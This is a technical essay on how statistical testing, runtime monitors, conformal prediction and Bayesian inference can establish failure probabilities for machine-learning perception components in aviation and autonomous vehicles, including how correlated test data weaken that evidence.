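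### When two small probabilities do not multiply

This architecture reduces the need to know the learned component's failure probability but does not remove it. If the network fails on one use in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one unhandled failure in a million uses. The correct calculation is

P(unhandled failure) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network has failed).

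The monitor's miss rate must be the rate for failures the network produces in service. Engineers more often measure the monitor separately, for example by simulating faults in ordinary conditions. They can multiply the resulting miss rate by the network's failure rate only if the two are independent, meaning that real network failures are no harder to catch than simulated ones.

Glare can break this condition when the network and monitor use the same camera. In an invented example, glare affects 0.5% of uses. The network fails on 10% of uses in glare and 0.05% of the others, which gives an average of about one in 1,000. The monitor has the same pattern, missing 10% of simulated faults in glare and 0.05% of the others, so it also averages about one in 1,000. But the probability that both fail is

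0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.995 × 0.0005 × 0.0005 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

That is one use in 20,000, or 50 times the product of the averages. Almost all of these joint failures occur in glare. Neither average reveals the problem, and a test campaign with few images of low sun would probably miss it.

Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ to get 10⁻⁸, because engineers cannot validate the independence that this requires. Separate sensors help but do not guarantee independence. Heavy rain can degrade both a camera and a laser scanner, and a team that forgets about snowploughs may omit them from the requirements for both channels. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov emphasise in *Mitigating potential deviations* that the benefit of using different designs depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. They cite the 2003 blackout in North America, where backup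 systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar.

A very simple monitor permits a stronger argument. Suppose engineers are 99.9% confident that its logic contains no faults, and the network is known to fail on one use in 1,000. Whether the logic is faulty does not depend on which image arrives next, so the probability that the network fails on the next use and the monitor's logic is faulty is 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. Joint failures caused by the monitor's logic almost certainly never happen, but there is a 0.1% chance that they happen on as many as one use in 1,000. This argument suits a monitor that compares a position with a boundary, because people can plausibly believe that such a program is free of faults. It does not suit a second neural network, and it does not cover failures caused by a bad position reading.

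### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can also monitor whether a mathematical proof still applies. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline with sonar and avoids obstacles. Before a mission, engineers prove that a model of the vehicle neither loses the pipeline nor hits an obstacle. The perception network is too complex to include in the proof, so they assume that its errors stay within certain bounds.

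Some assumptions must always hold: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers, it responds to commands as the model predicts, and its estimates of the pipeline's distance and direction are accurate enough. Others depend on what the obstacle detector reports. If it reports no obstacle, it must not have missed one. If it reports an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and its estimated distance roughly right. The published formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, but the accompanying explanation assigns them correctly.

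A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and the formula combines these estimates. The combined figure is meant as a lower limit on the probability that the mission is safe, because the mission may still be safe when an assumption fails, for example if the vehicle is far from any obstacle.

Shared causes matter here too, because one blurry sonar image can produce both a false obstacle and a meaningless distance. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.95. If they are independent, both hold with probability 0.9025, but if the same blurry images break both, that probability is 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities is too pessimistic in the second case, although it was too optimistic for the network and its monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues proposed a method for modeling these dependencies but reported no test results.

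### Tasks that have no simple check

A monitor can compare an altitude with a limit, but no short program can check whether an image contains a pedestrian, which is why a neural network is needed. Cofer observes that perception is a strength of machine learning but also the hardest function to verify, partly because its requirements are difficult to state. Ladkin similarly distinguishes precise domains, in which questions have definite answers, from vague ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a monitor for perception may itself have to use AI. Assuring that monitor then raises the same difficulties as assuring the component it guards.

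Defenders of the architecture can sometimes replace the difficult question with an easier one. A car's emergency braking system needs to detect only that something solid is in the way, not whether it is a pedestrian or a bicycle, and radar may do that without a camera. For a taxiing aircraft, GPS can check the position that the network estimates from an image. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone, in which the system ends the flight if the drone crosses a geofence, before it can reach a populated area. The geofence monitor needs only a position and a map, however badly the drone's other software performs.

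Known geometry can provide a partial check on perception. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position from points on the ground whose true locations are known, and pairs the estimate with a method for detecting outliers. This kind of check does not carry over to pedestrians, because their locations are not known in advance.

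A monitor that answers an easier question can produce more false alarms. A radar may report a metal sign above the road as an obstacle, and a car that brakes for every such reading creates another danger. A less sensitive monitor would miss more real obstacles, so engineers still have to estimate the rates of both false alarms and missed obstacles.

Restricting the system's operation can make the check easier. An aircraft that taxis only on a closed runway does not have to recognise pedestrians if a fence and ground staff keep them out. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest "micro-ODDs", small subdivisions of the operational design domain, to limit the trust placed in learned perception. Such restrictions make the system less capable, and something still has to detect when it leaves the conditions it was assured for.

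The remaining fallback is a person, who can recognise situations that no designer foresaw but needs time to notice the problem, understand it and act. *AI/ML Assurance*, a presentation by Brat, Ellis and Brandt from a NASA safety project, includes remote operation among the plans that NASA has studied for when an aircraft's own systems can't cope. Ladkin notes that researchers have known for decades that people supervise automation poorly, and cites at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react.

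In March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By Ladkin's account, the car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. The car did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a separate automatic braking system, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own.

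## How low a failure probability test data can establish

Engineers need to know roughly how often a learned component fails, even when it has a monitor and a backup. They can estimate this by testing the component on inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The calculations below assume that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that someone recognises every failure. Even under these favourable conditions, the number of tests limits how low a failure probability engineers can establish.

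### Testing without a failure

If a component fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, this drops below 5% when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

An engineer who sees 2,995 uses without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 10⁻³. A component with a failure probability of 10⁻³ or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty.

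For small probabilities, the number of tests is close to 3/*p*. The same rule applies to hours of operation, which gives these figures for aviation's safety targets:

| Safety target, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

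The component that detects No Entry signs is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take 14,978 approaches without a miss, which is feasible, at least with recorded or simulated images.

A good component can also fail the test. One with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times lower than the claim requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 uses. Engineers can allow for one failure by planning about 4,740 tests from the start. Extending the test only after seeing a failure lowers the confidence, because it gives a bad component a second chance to pass.

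### From a measured error rate to a limit

Most perception networks make some errors in any large test, so engineers need to know how far the true error rate might lie above the measured one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for *n* independent tests and a tolerance *ε* gives

P(|true rate − measured rate| > *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²).

In the airport-sign case, the network may miss the sign in 10% of test images, and its true miss rate must not exceed 12.4%. Pai sets the tolerance at half the gap, 0.012, and the right-hand side at 10⁻³. Rearranging gives

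*n* ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 images, after rounding up.

A network that misses the sign in 10% of those images then has a true miss rate of at most 11.2%, unless the sample was so unusual that it would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. Pai chose 10⁻³ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, but 10⁻³ is the chance that the test gives a bound below the true miss rate, whereas the target limits how often the system may fail.

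Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25, which occurs when the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. Misses at a rate of 0.1 have a variance of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An exact binomial calculation accounts for this lower variance. It shows that about 6,500 images, a quarter of Pai's figure, are needed to ensure that a network with a true miss rate of 11.2% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a measured rate of 10% or lower. A small part of the reduction comes from ignoring the harmless case in which the network is better than its test result, which alone would reduce the Hoeffding figure to 23,986. Pai calls the original number a pessimistic worst case and suggests an approximation to the binomial as one alternative.

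The difference is much larger for rare failures. To claim a failure probability below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence after a test without failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million uses and the exact calculation 2,995. But the exact calculation already uses all the information in a count of independent failures, so no other formula for the same count can reduce the billions in the table to thousands.

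### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each of a model's estimates and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Suppose engineers have 999 labelled images that they did not use to train the taxiing aircraft's network. They run the network on each image, record how far its estimate is from the true offset, and sort the errors by size. If they want the range to exclude the true offset at most 1% of the time, they take the 990th smallest error, say 1.4 metres, and report every later estimate as plus or minus 1.4 metres.

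The proof is by counting. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the chosen error only if it is among the ten largest, which has probability 10/1,000. In general, with *n* labelled images and a permitted miss rate *α*, engineers choose the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The proof needs no assumption about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution.

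The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 999 images the engineers might have collected. If their set is unlucky, the chosen error is too small, and it stays too small when used for later predictions. About one set in twenty gives a range that misses the truth more than 1.6% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If wet runways at dusk make up 2% of the images, the range could miss the true value on half of those images and no others, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also doesn't limit the range's width, so a range of plus or minus 8 metres may be valid but too wide to help with steering.

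Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024), whose work Pai cites, use conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on a neural network's reliability. The lowest miss rate the basic method described here can establish from *n* images is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in 1,000 with 999 images. At that rate, engineers are already using the largest error they have seen. As with failure-free testing, the data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the target rate, so a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion labelled images.

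### Dividing the input space into cells

Pai's failure probability adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that a model gets wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at the University of Liverpool, estimate the same quantity piece by piece in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

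failure probability = Σ *wᵢ eᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *eᵢ* is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. The weights *wᵢ* come from the operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use.

In an invented example with three cells, the weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the error shares are 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.2. The failure probability is the weighted sum, 0.00009 + 0.00009 + 0.002, or about 0.0022. More than nine tenths of it comes from the rarest cell. An unweighted average of the three error shares would be 0.067, about thirty times too high.

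Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They measured the smallest distance between points of different classes and divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each slightly smaller than that distance, so that all the points in a cell should share one correct answer. They estimated the weights with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every known point and adds the bumps together. They estimated the error shares by running the model on random points within each cell.

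Each cell needs a correct answer to compare the model with. A cell that contains known points takes their label. If it contains points of both classes, Dong and colleagues assume that the model gets everything in it wrong. In an empty cell, they treat the model's own most frequent answer as correct. This is the method's weakest step, because a model that is wrong throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there. They call this assumption strong when a model performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more data.

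Photographs have far too many pixels for a grid of cells, so a second network compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers. The researchers estimate the weights in that smaller space, then turn the compressed points back into clean images. Each cell consists of all the images that differ from one clean image by at most a fixed amount in any pixel. They test a random sample of these cells.

The table compares the resulting estimates with the ordinary error rates on test data. In adversarial training, developers train a network on images altered to cause errors, so that small changes to an image affect the network's output less.

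| Data and training | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 32% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16% | 9.7% |

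Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real use. If so, the error rate on fresh test data is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and the two columns should roughly agree, but they differ by a factor of ten for the sparse points. The rule for empty cells is a likely reason, since sparse data leave many cells empty. For the photographs, the ordinary network's estimate is much higher than its test error because the network often misclassifies images after small random changes to their pixels. That estimate assumes that real images vary as evenly as the random changes do.

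The upper confidence limits for the points are also doubtful. The published formula sets the limit at the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. For the main example, the stated variance of 0.000004 gives a limit of 0.0088, but the published limit is 0.0049, which results from adding 1.96 times the variance instead. Either the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations or the limits are too low.

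The method looks more useful for comparing versions of a network, as the case studies do. In one of them, an underwater vehicle in a simulated water tank used a network to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Dong and colleagues traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to equipment it was inspecting. They proposed basing the safety target on how well human divers perform, but found little data on how often divers make mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the network's estimated failure probability, but its average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

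On a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the estimates indicated that it could make the network less reliable overall. A third study covered CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Because the tool uses only 11 inputs, the researchers could also check it with 100,000 plain random samples, and they report equivalent results. A stronger test of the method would be to publish an estimate for the robot first and then count the signs it misreads in tens of thousands of new images.

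### A statistical verifier for landings

Engineers usually describe an operational design domain by a few conditions, such as distance and time of day, rather than by pixels. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses such conditions to estimate how often a network fails to detect the runway during a landing approach. Its notional hazard analysis assigns the detector assurance level C and a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

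Demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ by failure-free testing would take 29,956 approaches. The engineers had set aside 3,488 real images from nine flights for certification. Even if every image were independent and the network made no mistakes, these images would support a claim of only about 9 × 10⁻⁴.

They therefore used a statistical verifier, a program that chooses simulated test conditions one at a time. After each test, the verifier updates a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts the network's chance of failure under untried conditions. The verifier uses the surrogate to choose informative conditions, particularly around the boundary between success and failure. At the end, it weights the surrogate's predictions by how often each condition occurs and adds them up. The surrogate takes very little computation to run, so the sum can include as many conditions as the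 engineers like.

In their illustration, the engineers varied only two conditions. The glide angle was usually close to 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway ranged up to 4 nautical miles but was more often short. They deliberately stopped after 33 iterations. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target, and the network failed mostly at long range. The engineers suggest that using the detector only within 2 nautical miles would meet the target. They also propose improving the network and checking the simulator by flying the conditions that the verifier selected.

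The result shows well how to find weak spots with few tests. It is weaker evidence that a detector meets the 10⁻⁴ target, because the surrogate assumes that failures vary smoothly between tested points. A small cluster of failures between two of those points would not affect the estimate. Distance and angle also do not determine the image, since low sun or a wet runway can change it completely. Finally, the target applies to a whole approach, during which the aircraft passes through every distance, but the calculation draws one distance at a time.

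### The limit described in 1993

Two papers in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the strictest safety targets. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) accepted that random inputs give a program a failure probability, but argued that nobody could measure a probability low enough to meet these targets.

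They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from bug-removal data for six programs, collected in an earlier experiment, and found that reaching the target this way would take far too long. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of those figures predicted that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Each bug is rarer than the last, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. The shortest such wait for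 any of the six programs was 45,000 years.

Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. An experiment of feasible length can reveal this dependence between mediocre programs, but it cannot rule it out for excellent ones. Two versions that fail together once in ten million hours on average could run for 100 years without a joint failure.

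Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers usually do not rigorously demonstrate that software in the most critical roles meets its reliability requirement. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

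Within the 1993 limit, tests of learned components can support targets of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per use, which are enough for the No Entry signs and Xwing's runway detector. A claim of 10⁻⁹ must rely on something besides a count of successful tests.

### Starting from a stated belief

Engineers usually know more about a component than its test record shows. They may have reviewed its design or proved some of its properties, and Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. Before testing, an assessor describes how likely each possible failure probability seems. The assessor then uses the test results to update this description, called a prior.

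The simplest prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* uses without a failure, the probability that the next *m* uses will also succeed is

(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1).

With a uniform prior on the failure probability, a component that has succeeded in all 4,602 tests will succeed in all of its next 46 uses with probability 4,603/4,649, or 99%. For the next 4,603 uses, the probability is only 50%. By the same calculation, a hundred years without an accident would give an even chance of another hundred without one.

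Few assessors believe that all failure probabilities are equally likely, and a different prior could change the answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started from the view that much of the uncertainty about dependability claims comes from limited knowledge, so expert judgement is unavoidable. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then finds the worst result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

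Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this problem for a general case. They kept only the equal-likelihood prior's probabilities that the failure probability lies below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. This caution raises the number of successes needed for the same 99% confidence in the next 46 uses from 4,602 to 46,861.

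The extra tests guard against the possibility that the program's failure probability is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where the worst prior puts almost all its weight. A much less reliable program would almost certainly have failed during the test, and a much more reliable one would be unlikely to fail in the next 46 uses. A program with this failure probability has a small chance of surviving the test while still being unreliable enough to invalidate the claim.

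If the program fails once, the required total rises to 9,229 uses under the equal-likelihood prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. Both figures include the earlier successes and assume that repairing the fault has not made the program more reliable. This approach is more cautious than the common practice of repairing the fault and restarting the count.

A stronger belief can reduce the amount of testing dramatically. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults at all, and says nothing about how bad it might be otherwise. If *x* is the failure probability of the program in the faulty case, the probability of *m* further successes after *k* successes is at least the smallest value of

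(0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)^(*k*+*m*)) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)^*k*)

for any *x* between 0 and 1. Without any testing, this is 0.9. When *k* equals *m*, it is 0.974, and when *k* is ten times *m*, it is 0.996. Only the ratio matters when the numbers are large.

The same formula works approximately for hours. A system that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 0.99 probability of running for its next 10 million hours without failure. Under the 90% belief, about 34 million failure-free hours would support the same probability, whereas a claim of 10⁻⁹ without the belief would need 3 billion. The claim supported by 34 million hours is weaker because it covers only the next 10 million hours, but an operator may care only about those hours.

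This reasoning does not suit a runway detector, whose developers already know it makes errors. With this simple prior, a single observed failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of ultra-high reliability require stated beliefs that strongly influence the result. The calculations also assume independent tests, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, at worst, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

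How much further the method can be trusted depends on how well assessors judge the likelihood that a program is free of faults. Researchers could test this by collecting programs that assessors had rated 90% likely to be fault-free and counting how many later failed in service. If a third of them had failed, the 34 million hours would be worth much less.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

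Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their own limit. If a system receives few inputs in service but a computer can test each one quickly, the expected testing time is

time per test × number of inputs per mission / permitted failure probability.

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives an input once a day would need 16 months. They set the slower case aside because flight controls are fast and slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

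Some learned components are closer to the exception. An aircraft that passes a No Entry sign every two hours could miss at most two signs in a billion and still meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Demonstrating this would take 1.5 billion simulated approaches without a miss. Each approach lasts 1.2 seconds, so 1,000 computers running in real time would finish in about three weeks. The remaining obstacles would be obtaining 1.5 billion independent scenes and building a simulator accurate enough to include whatever goes wrong once in a billion approaches.

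Rare-event simulation techniques such as multilevel splitting reduce the computing further. In multilevel splitting, engineers define a score for how close the network is to an error, such as the margin between its top two answers. They run the network on 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 that come closest to an error. They then generate 1,000 similar inputs from those, keep the closest 100 again, and repeat until errors appear. Each stage keeps a tenth of the inputs, so nine stages reach events with a probability of 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹, after about 9,000 runs instead of billions.

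Splitting can produce very small estimates. Dong and colleagues applied a version of it to random changes to one handwritten digit and estimated the chance of a misclassification at 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁹. Their estimate for the same network over all digits was 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. The first estimate is much smaller because it covers only one kind of disturbance to one image that the network handles well. Splitting can also miss errors entirely if the score does not help predict them, as when the network is confident but wrong.

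A fair trial of splitting, or of a surrogate like Xwing's, would use a simulated system that fails about once in a million runs. Engineers can measure that rate directly with a few hundred million plain runs and then check whether the method gives the same estimate from a few thousand. This would test only the statistics. To test the simulator, they would also have to fly some of the conditions in which it predicts failure and some in which it predicts success.

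### Counting hours in service

A fleet accumulates hours faster than any test programme. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they reach the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for a claim of 10⁻⁵ in about five weeks. A claim of 10⁻⁷ takes ten years, and one of 10⁻⁹ takes a thousand years. Service records can therefore confirm the target for a major failure condition quickly and the target for a hazardous condition eventually, but only after the aircraft have been exposed to the risk.

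Operators can limit that risk by flying few hours at first and more as failure-free hours accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), whom Salako and Muhammad cite, call this bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation. Under the 90% belief used above, an operator who wants at least a 99% chance of a year without failure can plan to fly up to 29% of its failure-free hours so far. An operator with 1 million such hours could fly 290,000 in the next year and, if it repeated this each year, would reach a total of 30 million in about 13 years.

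A retrained network is a different function, so hours logged by the previous version count as evidence for the new one only if engineers can show that the new version is no worse on the inputs that matter. Developers who retrain every few months may never accumulate a long record for any one version.

Service records also leave out many of the errors that pilots correct. To count these, operators could save a random sample of camera images from every flight, have people label them, and publish the errors for each software version. A fleet that labelled 30,000 independent images a year could detect an error rate of one in 10,000 within that year. Assessing a rate of one in a billion would still take many years of such records.

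## Whether test data represent real operation

Every bound on a failure probability assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, the mix of inputs the component will receive in use. If either assumption is wrong, running more tests makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

### One sign in a hundred

The No Entry sign component fails if the network misses the sign in at least seven of the 12 images taken during an approach. If the images are independent and the miss rate is 0.1, the binomial formula gives a failure rate of one in 20,000 approaches.

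Suppose instead that the network misses one sign in a hundred in every image, perhaps because the paint has faded. The average miss rate stays at 0.1 if the network misses the other signs in 1/11 of images. The component then fails on a share of approaches equal to

0.01 + 0.99 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.01.

That is 50 times the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 times the binomial prediction. A test that counts only missed images cannot distinguish this network from one with independent misses.

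Counting failed approaches would expose the problem. The 26,393 images that Pai requires cover about 2,200 approaches, and the network would fail on about 22 of them, but the target allows fewer than one. The approaches must involve many different signs, however. If the testers work at one airport with 20 signs, there is an 82% chance that the network can read all 20, in which case more approaches to them will not reveal the fault.

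### What correlated images are worth

Statisticians describe the information lost to correlation with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would measure the average equally precisely. If any two errors in a group of *n* images have correlation *ρ*,

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In the example above, the correlation between misses on the same approach is 1/11, so 12 images give as much information about the average miss rate as 12/2 = 6 independent ones. Pai's test would therefore need twice as many images, about 53,000, to measure that rate as precisely as planned. That is a modest increase, but the same correlation multiplied the failures by 200. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this because it describes how well a test measures an average rather than how often several misses occur together.

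In a video, the correlation between errors usually fades as images get further apart. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a general formula for the equivalent number of independent images in this case. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor *ρ* with each step, *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses a simpler approximation for *n* images, *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*). Suppose a network misjudges one image in ten, and one error follows another with probability 0.7. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of 2/3, and five images provide about as much information as one independent image. Ten minutes of video at ten images a second contains 6,000 images, equivalent to only about 1,200 independent ones.

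These formulas need the correlation between the errors, which may differ from the correlation between the images. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) points out that errors can become uncorrelated over shorter distances than image features do, in which case an estimate based on the features is too cautious.

Whether a test shows anything can depend on the choice of unit. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied networks that find cars in laser scans of a road. Four networks process each scan, and the system discards a detection if their estimates of the car's position differ too much or their confidence that the car exists is too low. They chose a cut-off in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept the share of wrong detections below a limit in another, such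 as rain.

Patel and Jung ran 240 such tests on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When they counted each scan as independent, 168 tests gave a definite answer. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, only 5 did, all at a lenient limit of 10%. Showing that wrong detections stay below 1% takes at least 299 independent units to choose the cut-off and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has thousands of scans but only 150 recordings, each about 20 seconds long. Patel and Jung consider the recording the right unit unless someone shows that the scans are independent, because scans half a second apart show the same cars from nearly the same place.

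### Long runs without a failure

Correlation also weakens the evidence from failure-free tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model with two numbers, the failure probability *x* and the probability *λ* that another failure follows a failure. The probability of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

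A component that fails on one use in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 independent tests. If its failures come in runs averaging ten (*λ* = 0.9), that chance rises to 74%. Bringing it back to 5% takes about 30,000 tests.

The same paper considers an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, but does not know how strongly. Under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that doubt, confidence in the component rises as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero. The assessor cannot rule out that every test has the same outcome, in which case thousands of successes are no stronger evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a record without failures can support less confidence than one with some failures. It also finds that assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference.

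The pessimistic result depends on the extreme possibility that all the tests produce identical outcomes. Engineers can often exclude this, for example when the tests cover a hundred airports. Spreading tests over many places and days therefore provides stronger evidence than adding images from the same flights. Assessors should also check that a long run of successes did not come from easy tests or from a scoring program that misses failures.

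### Pai's defence of the binomial formula

Pai uses the binomial formula only to write requirements, which engineers must then verify on correlated images. This defence holds for the limit on missed signs per approach, which comes from the fault tree and does not depend on the formula, but not for the limit on misses per image. A network that misses every image of one sign in a hundred meets the limit of 0.1 per image, yet makes the component fail 50 times too often. Pai says the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" and that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and constant failure, but this network also lies between those extremes.

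Only the limit per approach rules out such a network, but verifying that limit requires 14,978 approaches without a missed sign, or about 180,000 images, whereas 2,200 approaches supply enough images for Pai's per-image test. Developers who rely on the limit per image can also work on the wrong fault. If they halve the misses on ordinary signs, the average miss rate drops from 0.1 to 0.055, but the component still fails on one approach in a hundred. With a limit on the share of signs that the network misses in most images, they would look for the actual fault instead.

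### From a domain description to a sampling plan

Even independent tests give misleading results if their conditions differ from those in operation. Engineers can anticipate some kinds of distribution shift, such as a rainy season, a new airport or a replacement camera, and plan tests for them, starting from the operational design domain.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the domain as a table. Each row covers one attribute of the scenery, the weather, other moving objects or the rest of the system. The columns give the attribute's permitted range, whether the domain includes or excludes it, how its values are distributed, and which sensor measures it. For a camera used during taxiing, one row might allow rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour and state that 85% of operations are in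 dry conditions. Engineers can use the ranges to decide which images to collect and the distributions to decide how many of each.

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) carried out such a plan for cameras that detect runways during landing. Their domain runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, with limits on the aircraft's position and angles. They divided this distance into three segments and drew ten random viewpoints per segment for each of about 980 runways. They rendered every viewpoint with five image sources, including two flight simulators, and had about 110,000 images after removing faulty ones. They reserved about half of the airports for testing so that no network could succeed by memorising runways from training.

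The plan covers the domain well but does not reproduce the operational profile. Bougacha and colleagues drew each value uniformly from its range, so positions well off the centreline appear as often as positions near it, although airliners mostly fly near it. The average error on these images is therefore not the failure probability in service. Their software can also use bell-shaped distributions or recorded flight paths, which would bring the images closer to real use.

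Checking that data match the domain is also worthwhile. Another team compared training images from the dataset's first version with the stated landing limits and found that only 64% fell within them.

### Correcting for a known shift

If engineers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can correct a test result without collecting new images. They weight each test image by

*w*(*x*) = probability of *x* in use / probability of *x* in the test,

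and take the weighted average of the errors.

In an invented test of 1,000 images, 900 show dry runways and 100 show wet ones. The network gets 9 dry images and 8 wet ones wrong, an error rate of 1.7%. At a new airport, 40% of the images will be wet. Each wet image now has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each dry one a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The corrected error rate is

(9 × 2/3 + 8 × 4) / 1,000 = 3.8%.

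The correction makes the estimate less precise, because eight errors now account for most of it. The effective sample size, a common measure of this loss of precision, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 500.

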